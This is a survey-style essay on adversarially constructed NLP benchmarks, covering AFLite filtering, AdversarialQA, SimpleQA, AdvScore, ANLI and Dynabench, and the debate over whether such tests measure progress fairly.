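Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how the choice of target model affects a filtered test. They used 18 target models and four datasets: MNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Unlike Le Bras and colleagues, they did not filter the tested models' training data. AFLite trained its classifiers on training questions and then removed predictable questions from the validation set. Phang, Chen and colleagues then tested each of the 18 models on all 18 versions of each test.

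Filtering with a stronger target model generally produced a harder test. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set. On the version filtered with the strongest target, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

The ranking of the models changed with the target. With strong targets, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few more correct answers could move a model up several places. Some instability is unavoidable when a test is so hard that every model is close to guessing. On the other two datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

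A filtered test also puts the model used to filter it at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered by the same pretrained model. Almost all fell, many by several places, and only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their rank. The researchers had fine-tuned the tested models separately from the ones used for filtering, so the penalty comes from weaknesses that remain after retraining. A freshly trained ResNet-50 shows the same effect on ImageNet-A.

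The filtered tests also contained more questions that people disagree on. In MNLI and SNLI, five crowdworkers had labelled each validation question, and the majority answer counted as correct. Agreement on the remaining questions fell as the target model became stronger, while agreement on the questions removed in the first round was consistently high. Some of the remaining questions may be hard but clear, and others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. A model can give a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question and still be marked wrong.

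Phang and colleagues still consider filtered tests useful, because they are harder for all but the weakest models, not only for the target. They recommend testing many models and not using the target's score to show how difficult a test is. Filtering with several targets at once might make the rankings fairer, but it would require more resources and still favour questions on which people disagree. For those questions, they suggest collecting more human answers and testing whether a model can predict their distribution.

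## Question writers who try to defeat a live model

A filter can only choose among questions that already exist. When a model answers on the writer's screen, the writer can see that a question was too easy, reword it and try again. Writers can then find weaknesses that no existing set of questions covers. But the result also depends on the writers' skill and on the rule for deciding when the model has failed.

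### Build It Break It

An early contest gave writers only part of this feedback. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes how four teams of "breakers" tried to defeat six systems that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The breakers could study the systems' answers to 500 sentences, but not to their own attempts. They took a sentence, changed it slightly and submitted both versions. A pair "broke" a system if the system got one version right and the other wrong.

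One review called a film "a little too willing" to enjoy its own weirdness. A team changed this to "just willing enough", which makes the review positive, but all six systems still classified it as negative. Each system got exactly one version wrong in 24% to 29% of all pairs. That understates the errors, because it leaves out pairs where a system got both versions wrong. The two teams that edited by hand did better than the two that generated their edits with software. Some of the teams' labels were doubtful, and Ettinger and colleagues recommended that other people check such labels in future.

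### Quiz questions written against a machine

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) showed question writers a model's output on screen as they wrote. The writers came from Quizbowl, a quiz contest for schools and universities. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that get steadily easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

The writers faced either a search system, which matches words with earlier questions and other text, or a neural network. While they typed, the screen showed the system's five best guesses and the point at which it first got the answer right. It also highlighted the words that mattered most. For the neural network, the highlighting estimates how much the probability of an answer would fall without a given word:

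$$\text{importance of word } i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i} \cdot v_i$$

where $f$ is the network's output for its answer and $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the word.

In one example, the answer is Johannes Brahms:

| | Clue | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer the pieces behind the "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". | Brahms |
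| After | The archivist of the Vienna Musikverein gave this composer a theme called "Chorale St. Antoni", perhaps by Ignaz Pleyel. | Chopin |

The writer noticed that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, and described Pohl's job instead of naming him. When naming the variations in a later sentence revealed the answer, the writer used their German title.

In this way, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions. To check that these weren't just harder for everyone, experienced players answered 60 of them and 60 ordinary championship questions. They got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted earlier on the new questions. The study shows that the rewriting made the questions harder for machines but not for experts. The questions aren't necessarily easy for people in general, most of whom couldn't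 name Brahms from either clue.

The questions were also harder for models that the writers had never faced. One such network answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly but only 32.4% of those written against the search system. Questions written against the neural network, however, hardly affected the search system. Wallace and colleagues suggest that writers who faced the search system removed more of the names that pointed to the answer, which all the models relied on.

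In live matches, a system by the company Studio Ousia beat a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but later lost 300–30 to a human team of similar strength on 40 questions written against the search system. The Studio Ousia system was not the target of those questions, but one of its components is a search system, so it probably shared some of the target's weaknesses.

The researchers sorted a sample of 100 questions by what made them difficult. In 38%, the writer had paraphrased a familiar clue, and 25% required several steps of reasoning. For instance, one clue describes a man by saying that someone gave the "I Have a Dream" speech at a building dedicated to him. The answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the model answered Martin Luther King Jr. Another 26% used facts absent from the models' training data, so failures on those questions show missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning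 about known facts.

### Beat the AI: three targets of increasing strength

Quizbowl writers are rare, so Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, gave the task to crowdworkers. They used passages from SQuAD and three target models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Each question went through the same steps:

1. The worker reads a passage, writes a question and marks the answer.
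2. The target model marks its own answer.
3. A program computes the word-overlap F1 between the two answers. Above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again.
4. Otherwise the worker wins and the question enters the dataset.

The 40% threshold allows for harmless differences between the worker's answer and the model's. If the worker marks "New York" and the model marks "New York City", F1 is 80% and the model wins.

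The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each model, and the three sets together are called AdversarialQA. Three other people also tried to answer each validation and test question, and the researchers kept a question only if at least one of them matched the writer's answer.

| Target model | Target's F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Questions that passed the human check | Human F1 on the test set |
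|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

Stronger target models led to questions that were harder for people too, much as stronger filters did with SNLI. For about one in six questions written against RoBERTa, none of the three people gave a matching answer. Some of these questions may have been valid but difficult, while others probably had unclear wording or a wrong answer. The training questions didn't go through this check, so they presumably include similar ones.

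Some questions defeated only one copy of a model. By construction, the original RoBERTa matched none of the answers in its test set exactly. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same data with a different random starting point, it matched 16.1%. For BERT the figure was 18.9%. They suggest using several models at once as the target, to reduce dependence on a single training run.

The questions also called for different kinds of reasoning. In samples of 100 from each dataset, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions written against the models more often involved paraphrases, outside knowledge or inferences that combine several facts. The target model's weaknesses influenced which kinds of questions people wrote. Of the questions written against BiDAF, 11% asked for a comparison, compared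 with 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa.

### What models learned from these questions

Bartolo and colleagues then trained models on 10,000 questions from each source and tested each model on questions from all four. The ordinary SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the others, so neither the number of questions nor the choice of passages explains the differences in scores. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores.

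| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF, by far the weakest target, helped it nearly as much on the RoBERTa test set as training it on questions written against RoBERTa itself (scores of 39.9 and 41.0). Such a dataset can therefore remain useful for training after its target is out of date. It becomes too easy to be a good test sooner. With all the training data combined, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the BiDAF test set, close to the human score of 78.5.

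Training on questions written against a stronger model lowered accuracy on ordinary SQuAD more. The drop disappeared when the researchers added the questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of using them alone. RoBERTa trained on the combined set scored 86.5 on SQuAD and 45.9 on the questions written against it, compared with 86.3 and 26.7 when trained on SQuAD alone.

BiDAF didn't benefit from this kind of training. It scored 11.6 on the matching test set after training only on questions written to defeat it, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions. The gains therefore depend on the model as well as the data. A later randomised experiment compared the two kinds of training data more strictly.

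### When the scoring rule picks the wrong winner

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own experience as question writers. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They wrote 100 questions to try to defeat a newer model on Dynabench, which used the same 40% rule.

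The platform credited them with 47 wins, two of which they attributed to their own mistakes in marking answers. In ten further cases it declared the model the winner although the model was wrong. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The right answer was a sequel to "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered with the title of the first film. All four of its words appear in the correct answer, which has six words without the article, so

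$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{4}{6}}{1 + \tfrac{4}{6}} = 0.8$$

This is the same score as for "New York" and "New York City", although here the missing words change the meaning. A rule based on word overlap can't distinguish the two cases, so it misses some real failures, and writers learn to avoid that kind of question.

A writer working alone needed about 26 minutes for each question that beat the model. Questions that asked for both "what" and "why", or that drew on separate parts of the passage, often succeeded. Romero Diaz and colleagues admit that many of their winning questions were unnatural. Writers are rewarded for beating the model, even if nobody would want to know the answer to their question.

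### SimpleQA: easy to check, hard to answer

OpenAI applied a milder version of the method to factual questions for large language models. For its SimpleQA benchmark, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), paid writers came up with questions that have one undisputed answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The writer saw four model answers to each question, nearly always from versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question if at least one answer was wrong.

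That is a weak condition. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and the four are independent, the question survives with probability

$$1 - p^4$$

At $p = 0.8$ this is 59%, so even a question that GPT-4 usually answers correctly has a good chance of being included. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished test correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used to select the questions, answered 28.9% correctly, so the difficulty wasn't specific to OpenAI's models.

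A second writer answered every question independently, and the researchers kept the 4,326 questions that passed this and other checks. A third person then answered a random 1,000 and agreed with the reference answer on 94.4%. After reviewing the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

The writers worked with web sources, while the models answered from memory, so the 94.4% doesn't mean that people find the questions easy. Hardly anyone knows who won that award without looking it up. "Simple" describes the grading, since a short, undisputed answer is easy to compare with a reference.

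A model that misses a SimpleQA question usually just hasn't memorized an obscure fact that most people wouldn't know either, whereas a model that misreads a Winograd schema fails at something people do without effort. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score almost perfectly when they can use tools such as web search, which is closer to the conditions the human writers had.

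SimpleQA does show models answering without knowing, a failure that people could avoid more easily. GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions and got 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 36.1% wrong. Models also consistently overstated their confidence when researchers asked them to rate it. But there are no human scores for this, and people are often overconfident too.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

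Haas and colleagues, at Google, found that SimpleQA was repetitive. It contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. They reduced it in several steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict the use of their pages by AI companies | 1,855 |
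| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest remaining questions | 1,000 |

They also corrected some answers and added acceptable ranges for numerical ones. For example, the original answer to how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 was 8,282, and the new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

The check for conflicting sources removed 12% of the remaining questions, four times the share OpenAI estimated were faulty. The two figures measure different things, since a conflict between sources doesn't always make a question faulty. But the way Haas and colleagues had selected questions probably contributed to the gap. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and selecting items that models get wrong raises the share of faulty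 ones, as Guo found with ImageNet.

SimpleQA's F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 55.1 on the original test to 58.4 after the corrections, then fell to 55.6 when the researchers removed the easiest questions. The similar scores on the original and final versions therefore don't show that the original errors were harmless.

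### Scores in 2026

Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, Wizwand's results table *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* listed scores on the original SimpleQA of 74.0% for ERNIE 5.0, 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 51.3% for GPT-5.

Such comparisons partly reflect how willing a model is to guess. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI reports that in its own test runs Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess and withdrew its earlier scores. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are better for comparing what models have memorized, but they no longer show whether a model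 recognizes what it doesn't know. Epoch AI also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen the test during training.

Google has since used the same kind of selection for questions that reflect what users want to know. For *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept 2,104 questions that were difficult for a group of open models and can be answered from Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5 scored 55.8%. These questions may matter more to users than the founding dates of municipalities, but they still test memory.

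### AdvScore: are the questions still harder for models than for people?

A dataset written against one model may become easy for later ones, and some of its questions may have been unclear from the start. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score called AdvScore to detect both problems. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The probability that participant $i$, a person or a model, answers question $j$ correctly is

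$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the participant's skill, $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ is its discriminability, which measures how strongly skill affects the result. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard, but skilled participants do better on it. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state, so skill hardly helps and $\gamma_j$ is close to zero.

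In words, AdvScore is people's advantage over models, reduced if experts disagree and increased if the question separates skilled from unskilled participants:

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

The margin $\mu_j$ is a typical above-average person's probability of answering correctly minus a typical above-average model's. The disagreement $\delta_j$ is the average deviation among the most skilled people's probabilities. The bonus $\kappa_j$ depends on the total information the question gives about participants, summed over every level of skill. For positive $\gamma_j$ this total equals $\gamma_j$, so $\kappa_j = 1 - e^{-\gamma_j}$. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

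| Dataset | Margin | Disagreement | Bonus | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA: new questions by trivia experts | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Trick Me If You Can | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2: claims for fact-checking | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle: two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 on, so models were already better at them than skilled people. The Quizbowl questions scored highest with the models of 2020, but their score fell sharply as the comparison included newer models. AdvQA's score declined least, but Sung and colleagues created the dataset and gave prizes to the writers with the highest AdvScores. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the positive scores may not hold for the models of 2026.

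The formula is better for comparing datasets than for judging single questions. Each participant has one skill value per dataset, so if the typical skilled person has a higher value than the typical skilled model, the margin is positive for every question with a positive $\gamma_j$, even one that most models answered correctly. This may be why every question in AdvQA got a positive score.

The deduction for disagreement also does little to catch unclear questions. For the question about Georgia, $\gamma_j$ is near zero, so every expert gets a probability of about 50% and $\delta_j$ is near zero. The question scores low only because its margin is also near zero.

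A high AdvScore also doesn't mean that people find a question easy. If skilled people answer a question correctly 40% of the time and skilled models 10%, the margin is 0.30, well above AdvQA's average, even though the people usually get it wrong. To find questions that are easy for people and hard for models, researchers would also need to set a minimum for human accuracy.

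## Repeated rounds of writing and retraining: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

A dataset written against one model can soon become too easy, as the questions written against BiDAF nearly did for RoBERTa. One remedy is to retrain the target model on the new examples and have people try to fool it again. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this over three rounds in *Adversarial NLI*. They hoped to create a benchmark that stays ahead of models as they improve, instead of a fixed one that eventually saturates. Their dataset, ANLI, has 162,865 training items and 3,200 test items, and it became the starting point for the Dynabench platform.

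### One round of Adversarial NLI

Each round had five steps:

1. A crowdworker sees a short passage, called the context, and a target label. The label is "definitely correct" (entailment), "definitely incorrect" (contradiction) or neither (neutral).
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label but that the target model might label differently.
3. The model labels the hypothesis, and the worker sees the probability it gives each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
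4. If the model is wrong, two other people label the item. If only one of them agrees with the writer, a third decides. Writers earn a bonus for errors that these verifiers confirm.
5. The researchers build the test set from confirmed errors only. They train a new model on the remaining items, including those the old model got right, and start the next round with new contexts.

One context is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch during a match while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was entailment, and the worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The model predicted "neutral", but both verifiers agreed with the worker. The worker suspected that the word "believed" had caused the model's error.

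| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | Several copies of RoBERTa | Several copies of RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | The same, plus FEVER (fact-checking) and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to articles |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Model errors according to the writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
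| Verified model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |

The verified model error rate is the share of human-written examples that the target model gets wrong and other people confirm are correctly labelled. In rounds 2 and 3, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Without verification, many of the test items would have had doubtful labels.

The rate rose slightly in round 3 because the researchers added new kinds of text. On Wikipedia contexts alone, it fell further, to 6.92%. The much larger drop after round 1 doesn't show how much retraining helped, because the researchers also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa and switched at random between several copies of the model so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single one.

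### What models learned from ANLI

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy as Nie and colleagues added training data. Guessing would score 33% on each ANLI round.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| Plus FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
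| Plus round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Plus round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| All of these, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |

Adding the ANLI data greatly raised accuracy on ANLI itself without reducing accuracy on SNLI or MNLI. But most of the gain on each round came from training on that same round. We can't tell from RoBERTa's scores whether earlier rounds help with later ones, because the researchers chose later test items that RoBERTa got wrong. BERT is a fairer test because it was the target only in round 1. Its score on round 3 was 28.8% without any ANLI data, 33.4% (only the level of guessing) after training on rounds 1 and 2, and 46.1% after training on round 3 as well.

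The last row of the table shows that on rounds 2 and 3, a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored within 3 points of one also given the context. On round 1, adding the context raised accuracy by 24 points. Nie and colleagues take the small gap on rounds 2 and 3 as evidence that the test items are extremely hard. It also means that cues in the hypotheses could account for most of RoBERTa's gains on these rounds. The cues are specific to ANLI, since a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI did no better than guessing.

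Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on other researchers' tests from 62.1% to 80.6% for numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% for antonyms. Accuracy hardly changed on tests of negation and misleading word overlap, or on the hard SNLI items that hypothesis-only classifiers get wrong. The gain in numerical reasoning fits what the crowdworkers wrote, since more than 30% of a sample of items from each of the first two rounds involved numbers, mostly dates and ages.

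Most of ANLI's training items never fooled a model. Judging by the error rates, only about 6% of them can be confirmed errors, since 6,400 of the roughly 16,000 confirmed errors went into the development and test sets. With equal amounts of data, confirmed errors were much more useful for training than unconfirmed items, particularly in later rounds. ANLI's benefits for training therefore come from a mixture of both, and its results don't show what would happen if models trained only on their own mistakes.

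### How reliable are the labels?

A language expert reviewed 500 development items from each round and flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. The verifiers' answers suggest more disagreement. Each of the first two verifiers chose the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1 and 83.9% in round 3. These rates look much like those for SNLI (85.8%) and MNLI (85.2%), but they appear to cover only development and test items, which had already passed the check. At least one of the first two verifiers had to agree with the writer on every such item, so the share of items on which the other one disagreed is

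$$2 \times (1 - 0.839) \approx 32\%$$

in round 3, and 28% in round 1. Many of these disagreements may be careless mistakes, but a person who answers like a typical verifier would score about 84% on round 3, and probably less on items that hadn't been selected for agreement. ANLI is therefore not a collection of items that nearly everyone gets right.

Some ANLI labels depend on how literally people read. In one story, Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis says he "gave some of the information", and its label is contradiction, because people usually say "some" when they mean "not all". The model answered "entailment", which is right in formal logic. Other labels depend on the date. One context describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 film "Toolbox Murders", and the hypothesis says the film is both 41 and 15 years old. The label, entailment, was correct in 2019.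 A model that does the same arithmetic in 2026 gets 48 and 22, so it would reject the hypothesis and be scored as wrong on ANLI.

### Scores since 2019

GPT-3 did barely better than guessing on ANLI in 2020, even with worked examples in the prompt. In November 2024, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on round 3. Without worked examples, the models did poorly. With a few, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70% accuracy, including the largest, which had 405 billion parameters.

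Memorization doesn't seem to explain the higher scores. Almost every ANLI item shared a sequence of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with the training text of two models the researchers had trained. This overlap is unsurprising because the contexts come from public sources, and the researchers found no convincing sign that it raised accuracy.

Madaan and colleagues tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Leading models of 2026 should do better, particularly if they reason before answering, but developers of large language models rarely report scores on NLI tests. Researchers still use ANLI for other purposes. For instance, *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses round 3 to study how the length of worked examples in a prompt affects models.

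If verifiers agree with the labels about 84% of the time, a model that scores 70% on round 3 has less room to improve than the 30-point gap to 100% suggests. On MNLI, Madaan and colleagues examined 40 apparent errors by the largest Llama model and found some ambiguity in every one. They didn't repeat this for ANLI, so their study doesn't show how many of the remaining errors there are real.

### Dynabench

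In 2020, researchers at Facebook and several universities turned the procedure into a public website, Dynabench. Kiela and colleagues object that fixed benchmarks give misleading scores and stay the same when models improve. On Dynabench, each new round starts with the best current models, and people write examples that both test those models and help train better ones.

A visitor to the site writes an example, sees the model's answer immediately, and can display which words influenced it most. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model. The site started with four tasks:

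| Task | Rounds | Examples | Verified model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues conclude from these rates that language processing is "far from solved". They warn against comparing the tasks, which used different models and interfaces. The 33% rate for NLI is also puzzling. Nearly all of the NLI examples come from ANLI, whose own paper gives an overall rate of 9.52%. The Dynabench total is only about 1,000 examples larger, and even if all of these were confirmed errors, the rate would be about 10%. The two papers must have counted differently, so the 33% rate is poor evidence of how easily people could fool the models.

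The sentiment task included an experiment on how to get varied examples. Some workers edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model, while others wrote one from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied, because workers usually changed a lot and the original reviews gave them more material.

Dynabench's developers wanted anyone to be able to run a task with a target model, a set of contexts and people to write examples. Dynatask, a 2022 extension, made this easier by generating the web pages and setting up the model hosting from a short configuration file. MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs benchmarks for computer hardware, later took over the platform from Facebook.

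### Four rounds of hate speech

The hate speech dataset, by Bertie Vidgen and coworkers, follows the original plan more closely than ANLI does, because the researchers used the same type of target model throughout. They first trained RoBERTa on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. In each of four rounds, annotators wrote statements, hateful or not, that they hoped the model would misclassify, and the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far.

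Deciding what counts as hate is harder than answering most NLI questions, so the team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. From the second round on, the analysts also recorded which group a statement attacked and how, for example by dehumanizing its members. For about half of the entries in these rounds, they wrote a minimally changed version with the opposite label, as in a contrast set. This kept the model from simply learning that certain words or topics indicate hate.

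The error rate fell over the four rounds, and the later models were the most accurate on every round's data. Models could have achieved this by learning the habits of a small group of analysts, so the researchers also used HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests similar to CheckList. The final model scored 94%, better than the models that HateCheck's developers had tested. This is better evidence of general improvement than the ANLI results, because nobody had written or selected the HateCheck items to fool this model. But a model trained on 41,000 carefully written ordinary examples might also have improved, so the result doesn't show that the model had to be part of the data collection.

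### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, and George Dahl of Google accept most of the case against existing benchmarks but reject the remedy. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark is valid only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task.
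2. For that, the test items have to cover the full range of language and skills that the task requires.
3. Selecting items that a target model gets wrong tends to remove the skills that this model has already mastered.
4. A new model can therefore lack those skills without losing points.
5. A higher score on such a test may then mean only that the new model makes different mistakes from the target, and not that it makes fewer.

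Suppose half the items in a task involve negation and half involve numbers. The target model gets all the negation items and half the number items right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. A new model gets 60% of the negation items and 80% of the number items right, for 70% overall. The test contains only items the target got wrong, all of which involve numbers. If the new model does as well on these as on other number items, it scores 80% and the target scores zero, although the target is more accurate on the whole task.

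Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards the wrong kind of research. A developer could raise a new model's leaderboard score without making real progress by avoiding all the text used to train the target model, so that the two models make less similar mistakes.

The third step depends more than the others on how researchers collect the data. It applies most clearly to a filter that keeps only the examples a model gets wrong from a fixed pool. People who write new examples can combine a skill that models already handle well with a difficult one, for instance by putting a negation into a question about dates, so the easier skill doesn't have to disappear from the data. ANLI's test items still involve a wide range of skills. The share involving numbers fell from 38% in round 1 to less than 20% in round 3, as the argument predicts if the models had become better with numbers. But round 3 also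 used less Wikipedia text, which is full of dates, and this may explain the fall just as well.

ANLI offers some support for the last step. On round 3, XLNet scored 48.3% and RoBERTa 44.4% after training on the same data, although RoBERTa was better on SNLI and MNLI. RoBERTa was the model that the round's writers had tried to fool, and Phang and colleagues later found that models used to filter a test were at the same disadvantage on it. But the difference on ANLI is only about two standard errors, and it is hard to rule out that XLNet is better at this kind of item.

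Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks. They want tests that cover the task, have reliable labels, contain enough items to detect small differences, and don't reward social bias. This would be expensive too. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

They do accept one adversarial method, a competition that measures how hard it is to find valid examples that defeat each of several systems. Each system faces examples written against it, so none is at a disadvantage from being the only target. The verified model error rate would measure this difficulty if the same writers worked against every system, with the same contexts and rules. The published rates for ANLI don't meet that condition.

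### How the Dynabench developers reply

Kiela and colleagues don't mention Bowman and Dahl, but they answer several closely related objections.

They agree that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data, so they recommend also testing models on ordinary data, preferably text that nobody wrote for an experiment. They also recommend keeping the tests from all earlier rounds. This answers much of the objection about missing skills, because a model that could no longer handle negation would do badly on the older tests. But those tests include the benchmarks that Dynabench was meant to replace. They can show that a model has become worse, but they can't show which model is best if the leading ones all score near the top.

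The developers suggest using several target models with different designs, because an example that fools several of them is less likely to reflect the quirks of any one. They had begun to do this in the fourth NLI round, with two types of model. However, the test can still leave out skills that all the targets already have, and every target is still at a disadvantage compared with models that weren't used as targets.

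Kiela and colleagues concede that no one can include models that don't exist yet. They assume that a group of good current models is a reasonable substitute, but say they have "no guarantees". GPT-3 already differed considerably from the fine-tuned models of 2019, so this assumption has become harder to defend.

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" compares changing test sets with the annual machine translation contests, whose participants know that scores from different years aren't comparable. The comparison is reasonable if everyone enters the latest round, but less so if some models have scores only for old rounds and others only for new ones.

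### Has the target kept moving?

ANLI has lasted much longer than GLUE, which saturated within a year. The best reported score on round 3 rose from 48.3% in 2019 to just under 70% in the 2024 experiments, where round 3 still separated large models from small ones. New rounds can't explain why ANLI lasted. Nie and colleagues wrote that they could always collect another round if the benchmark saturated, but by the time of the Dynabench paper the fourth round had added only about 1,000 examples. The papers from 2024 and 2026 both use round 3, so in practice ANLI has become a fixed benchmark. It lasted because its items were hard for models, and perhaps because people disagree about some of the labels.

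The 2026 study of saturation by Akhtar and colleagues provides less support for benchmarks that keep changing than its conclusions suggest. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as an example of a design that resists saturation, but they are judging the design, since Dynabench is not among the 60 benchmarks they measured. They did measure ANLI, but only as a fixed test.

Two benchmarks in the study receive regular updates, and both count as saturated. On a scale from 0 to 1, LiveBench has a saturation index of 0.99 and LiveCodeBench 0.77. These figures depend on the study's discount for test size, which counts 1,000 items as about 32. Without the discount, LiveBench's index would still be about 0.70, but LiveCodeBench's would be almost zero. Only LiveBench is good evidence that updates can fail to separate the leading models' scores. Its top models scored close together at about 79%, which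 is far from solving the benchmark.

Across all 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that saturation was best predicted by a benchmark's age and the size of its test set, with more saturation in older benchmarks and less in those with larger test sets. The result for size follows partly from the saturation formula, in which the same difference between two models counts for more on a larger test. Keeping the test answers private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private answers. The study therefore can't show whether secrecy or regular updates help, and its advice to add adversarial rounds is based more on reasoning than on measurements.

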